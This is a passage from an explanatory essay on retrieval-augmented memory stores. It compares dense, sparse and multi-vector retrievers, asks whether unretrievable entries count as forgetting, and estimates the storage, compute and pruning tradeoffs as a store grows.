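BM25 avoids this problem because its "embedding" has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, but it depends on exact wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, compared with 39% for a Qwen3 embedding model.

Multi-vector retrievers such as GTE-ModernColBERT keep an embedding for every token and score a passage by

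score = Σ (best similarity between this question token and any passage token)

summing over the tokens of the question. The token for "quokkas" can find its match however many other things the profile lists. After training on LIMIT, such a model had almost perfect recall on new questions in the tests by Wikum and colleagues. *NeoMME* (2026) notes that some patterns of relevance need exponentially long single embeddings but only moderately sized multi-vector ones. It also warns that this doesn't make multi-vector retrieval better on every task, and that storage grows with the number of tokens.

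A language model that reads the passages together also avoids this problem. Weller and colleagues put all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions into one prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly. A store of 50,000 profiles can't be put into one prompt, so it still needs a first search to choose which profiles the model reads.

### Distractors in the prompt

The Gemini result also shows how well a strong reader can ignore irrelevant text, since 44 of the 46 profiles were distractors for each question. Extra distractors also barely reduced Llama 3.1 70B's performance in the HoH test when the prompt contained the right passage and no outdated one.

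Distractors do more harm when the answer is missing, as HippoRAG 2's answers to unanswerable questions showed. Rajesh and colleagues cite work showing that models use information less reliably as prompts get longer, especially information in the middle of the prompt. So an operator can't fully make up for a weak retriever by passing on 100 passages instead of ten. A reranker can shorten the list again, but it can also discard the right passage. In the MassiveDS study, reranking 500 candidates improved the answers to factual questions, but the results fell well short of those from a reranker that could see the correct answer.

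### Is an entry forgotten if nobody can find it?

New entries can push an old page so far down the ranking that the reader no longer receives it. If the maintenance assistant could once answer a question from that page and now can't, the failure counts as forgetting under backward transfer, which compares answers from before and after the store grew. One could object that this isn't forgetting, because the page is still in the store and a better retriever or a more exact question would find it.

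But weights can also keep traces of facts that a model no longer produces, as the twenty-fact experiment suggested, and researchers still call that forgetting. For consistency, I think an entry that remains in the store but is no longer retrieved should also count as forgetting when someone judges the whole system.

The cause, however, is much easier to find in a store. An operator can ask the old questions again and supply the right passage by hand. Suppose the assistant scored 80% in the first month and scores 62% now. If it scores 81% with the passage supplied, the search caused the drop. If it still scores 62%, the problem is in the passage or the reader.

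Some entries were never findable. *With Argus Eyes* describes "blind spots", particular people, places or things that a retriever tends to miss, and reports that simple classifiers can predict them. In Simon's sense, the system never learned such an entry, so it has not forgotten it. An operator could catch many of these cases by asking a few test questions whenever they add an entry.

Training a retriever to fix its search failures can itself cause classical forgetting. When S and colleagues trained a Qwen3 embedding model on LIMIT, its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a set of ordinary web searches, fell from 63% to 38%, even though the passages had not changed. A multi-vector model lost only about one point after similar training, which is another reason to accept the extra storage such models need.

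### Storage, search and writing

The embeddings usually take up more space than the text. Karpukhin and colleagues' 21 million Wikipedia passages come to about 13 gigabytes of text, assuming six bytes per word. One embedding of 768 numbers per passage, at four bytes per number, adds 65 gigabytes. A multi-vector index with 128 numbers for each of about 130 tokens per passage would take about 1.4 terabytes before compression. Compressing the embeddings, for example by merging those of similar tokens or rounding the numbers, removes some of the detail that separates close candidates.

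Search time doesn't have to grow much as the store grows. Comparing a question with every embedding takes twice as long when the store doubles, but approximate indexes skip most of the comparisons. Their search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the store's size. RETRO used an approximate index to search 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds. However, these indexes sometimes miss the closest entry.

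Adding plain passages to a store takes much less computation than training a model on them. Shao and colleagues' encoder has 177 million weights and reads each token once. The usual estimate is two operations per weight to read a token and six to train on it, so indexing a token takes about 1/120 of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on it. Their comparison covers only this one-time computation. With a store, every question also requires a search and a longer prompt, so a heavily used system could eventually use more computation on retrieval than it saved on training.

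Structured stores take far more compute to write. HippoRAG 2 uses a language model to extract facts from every passage. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ran this step with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s (high-end AI chips), and it took about 1.1 seconds per passage.

| Passages | Extraction time, one after another |
| --- | --- |
| 11,656 (their MuSiQue collection) | 3.6 hours |
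| 1 million | 12.7 days |
| 21 million (Wikipedia) | 268 days |

More machines would shorten the processing time. Processing the MuSiQue collection with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, finished within 24 hours and cost less than $2, or less than $172 per million passages.

Linking synonyms may be a bigger obstacle than the extraction. HippoRAG 2 looks for synonyms among all the phrases in its graph, and the 85,288 phrases from MuSiQue form about 3.6 billion pairs. If the number of phrases grew in proportion to the number of passages, a million similar passages would contain about 86 times as many phrases and form over 7,000 times as many pairs. An approximate index can avoid most of these comparisons, but it will miss some links.

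### Keeping the store small

An operator can limit growth by deleting entries, merging them, or moving some to a slower store.

Deleting records made the hospital agent described earlier slightly more accurate, but a similar deletion rule worsened the performance of another agent whose outputs were scored by a less reliable judge. How often a record is used is also a poor guide to its value, because a mechanic may need the instructions for a fire in the pump room only once.

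Merging is safest for duplicates. Shao and colleagues found that removing them helped accuracy on NQ keep rising as the store grew, presumably because copies of one passage would otherwise fill several of the three places in the prompt. Merging different entries into a summary is riskier. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute RAPTOR's poor results on factual and multi-hop questions to the summaries it adds to its store. In the puzzle experiments, raw records also worked better than rewritten notes. If a merged entry replaces its sources, the operator can no longer check it against them or cleanly remove the part that came from a bad source.

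Tiered storage keeps everything, but the system searches a small, fast store of recent or frequently used entries first and turns to the full archive only if necessary. This can improve accuracy as well as speed. By the bell-curve estimate, a retriever with a G of 4 ranks an average of 0.3 irrelevant passages above the right one among 10,000 entries, compared with 32 among a million. The weak point is deciding when to search the archive. If a mechanic asks about an old pump whose manual has moved there, the fast store will probably return pages about newer pumps, and if the reader answers from those pages, the system never searches the archive.
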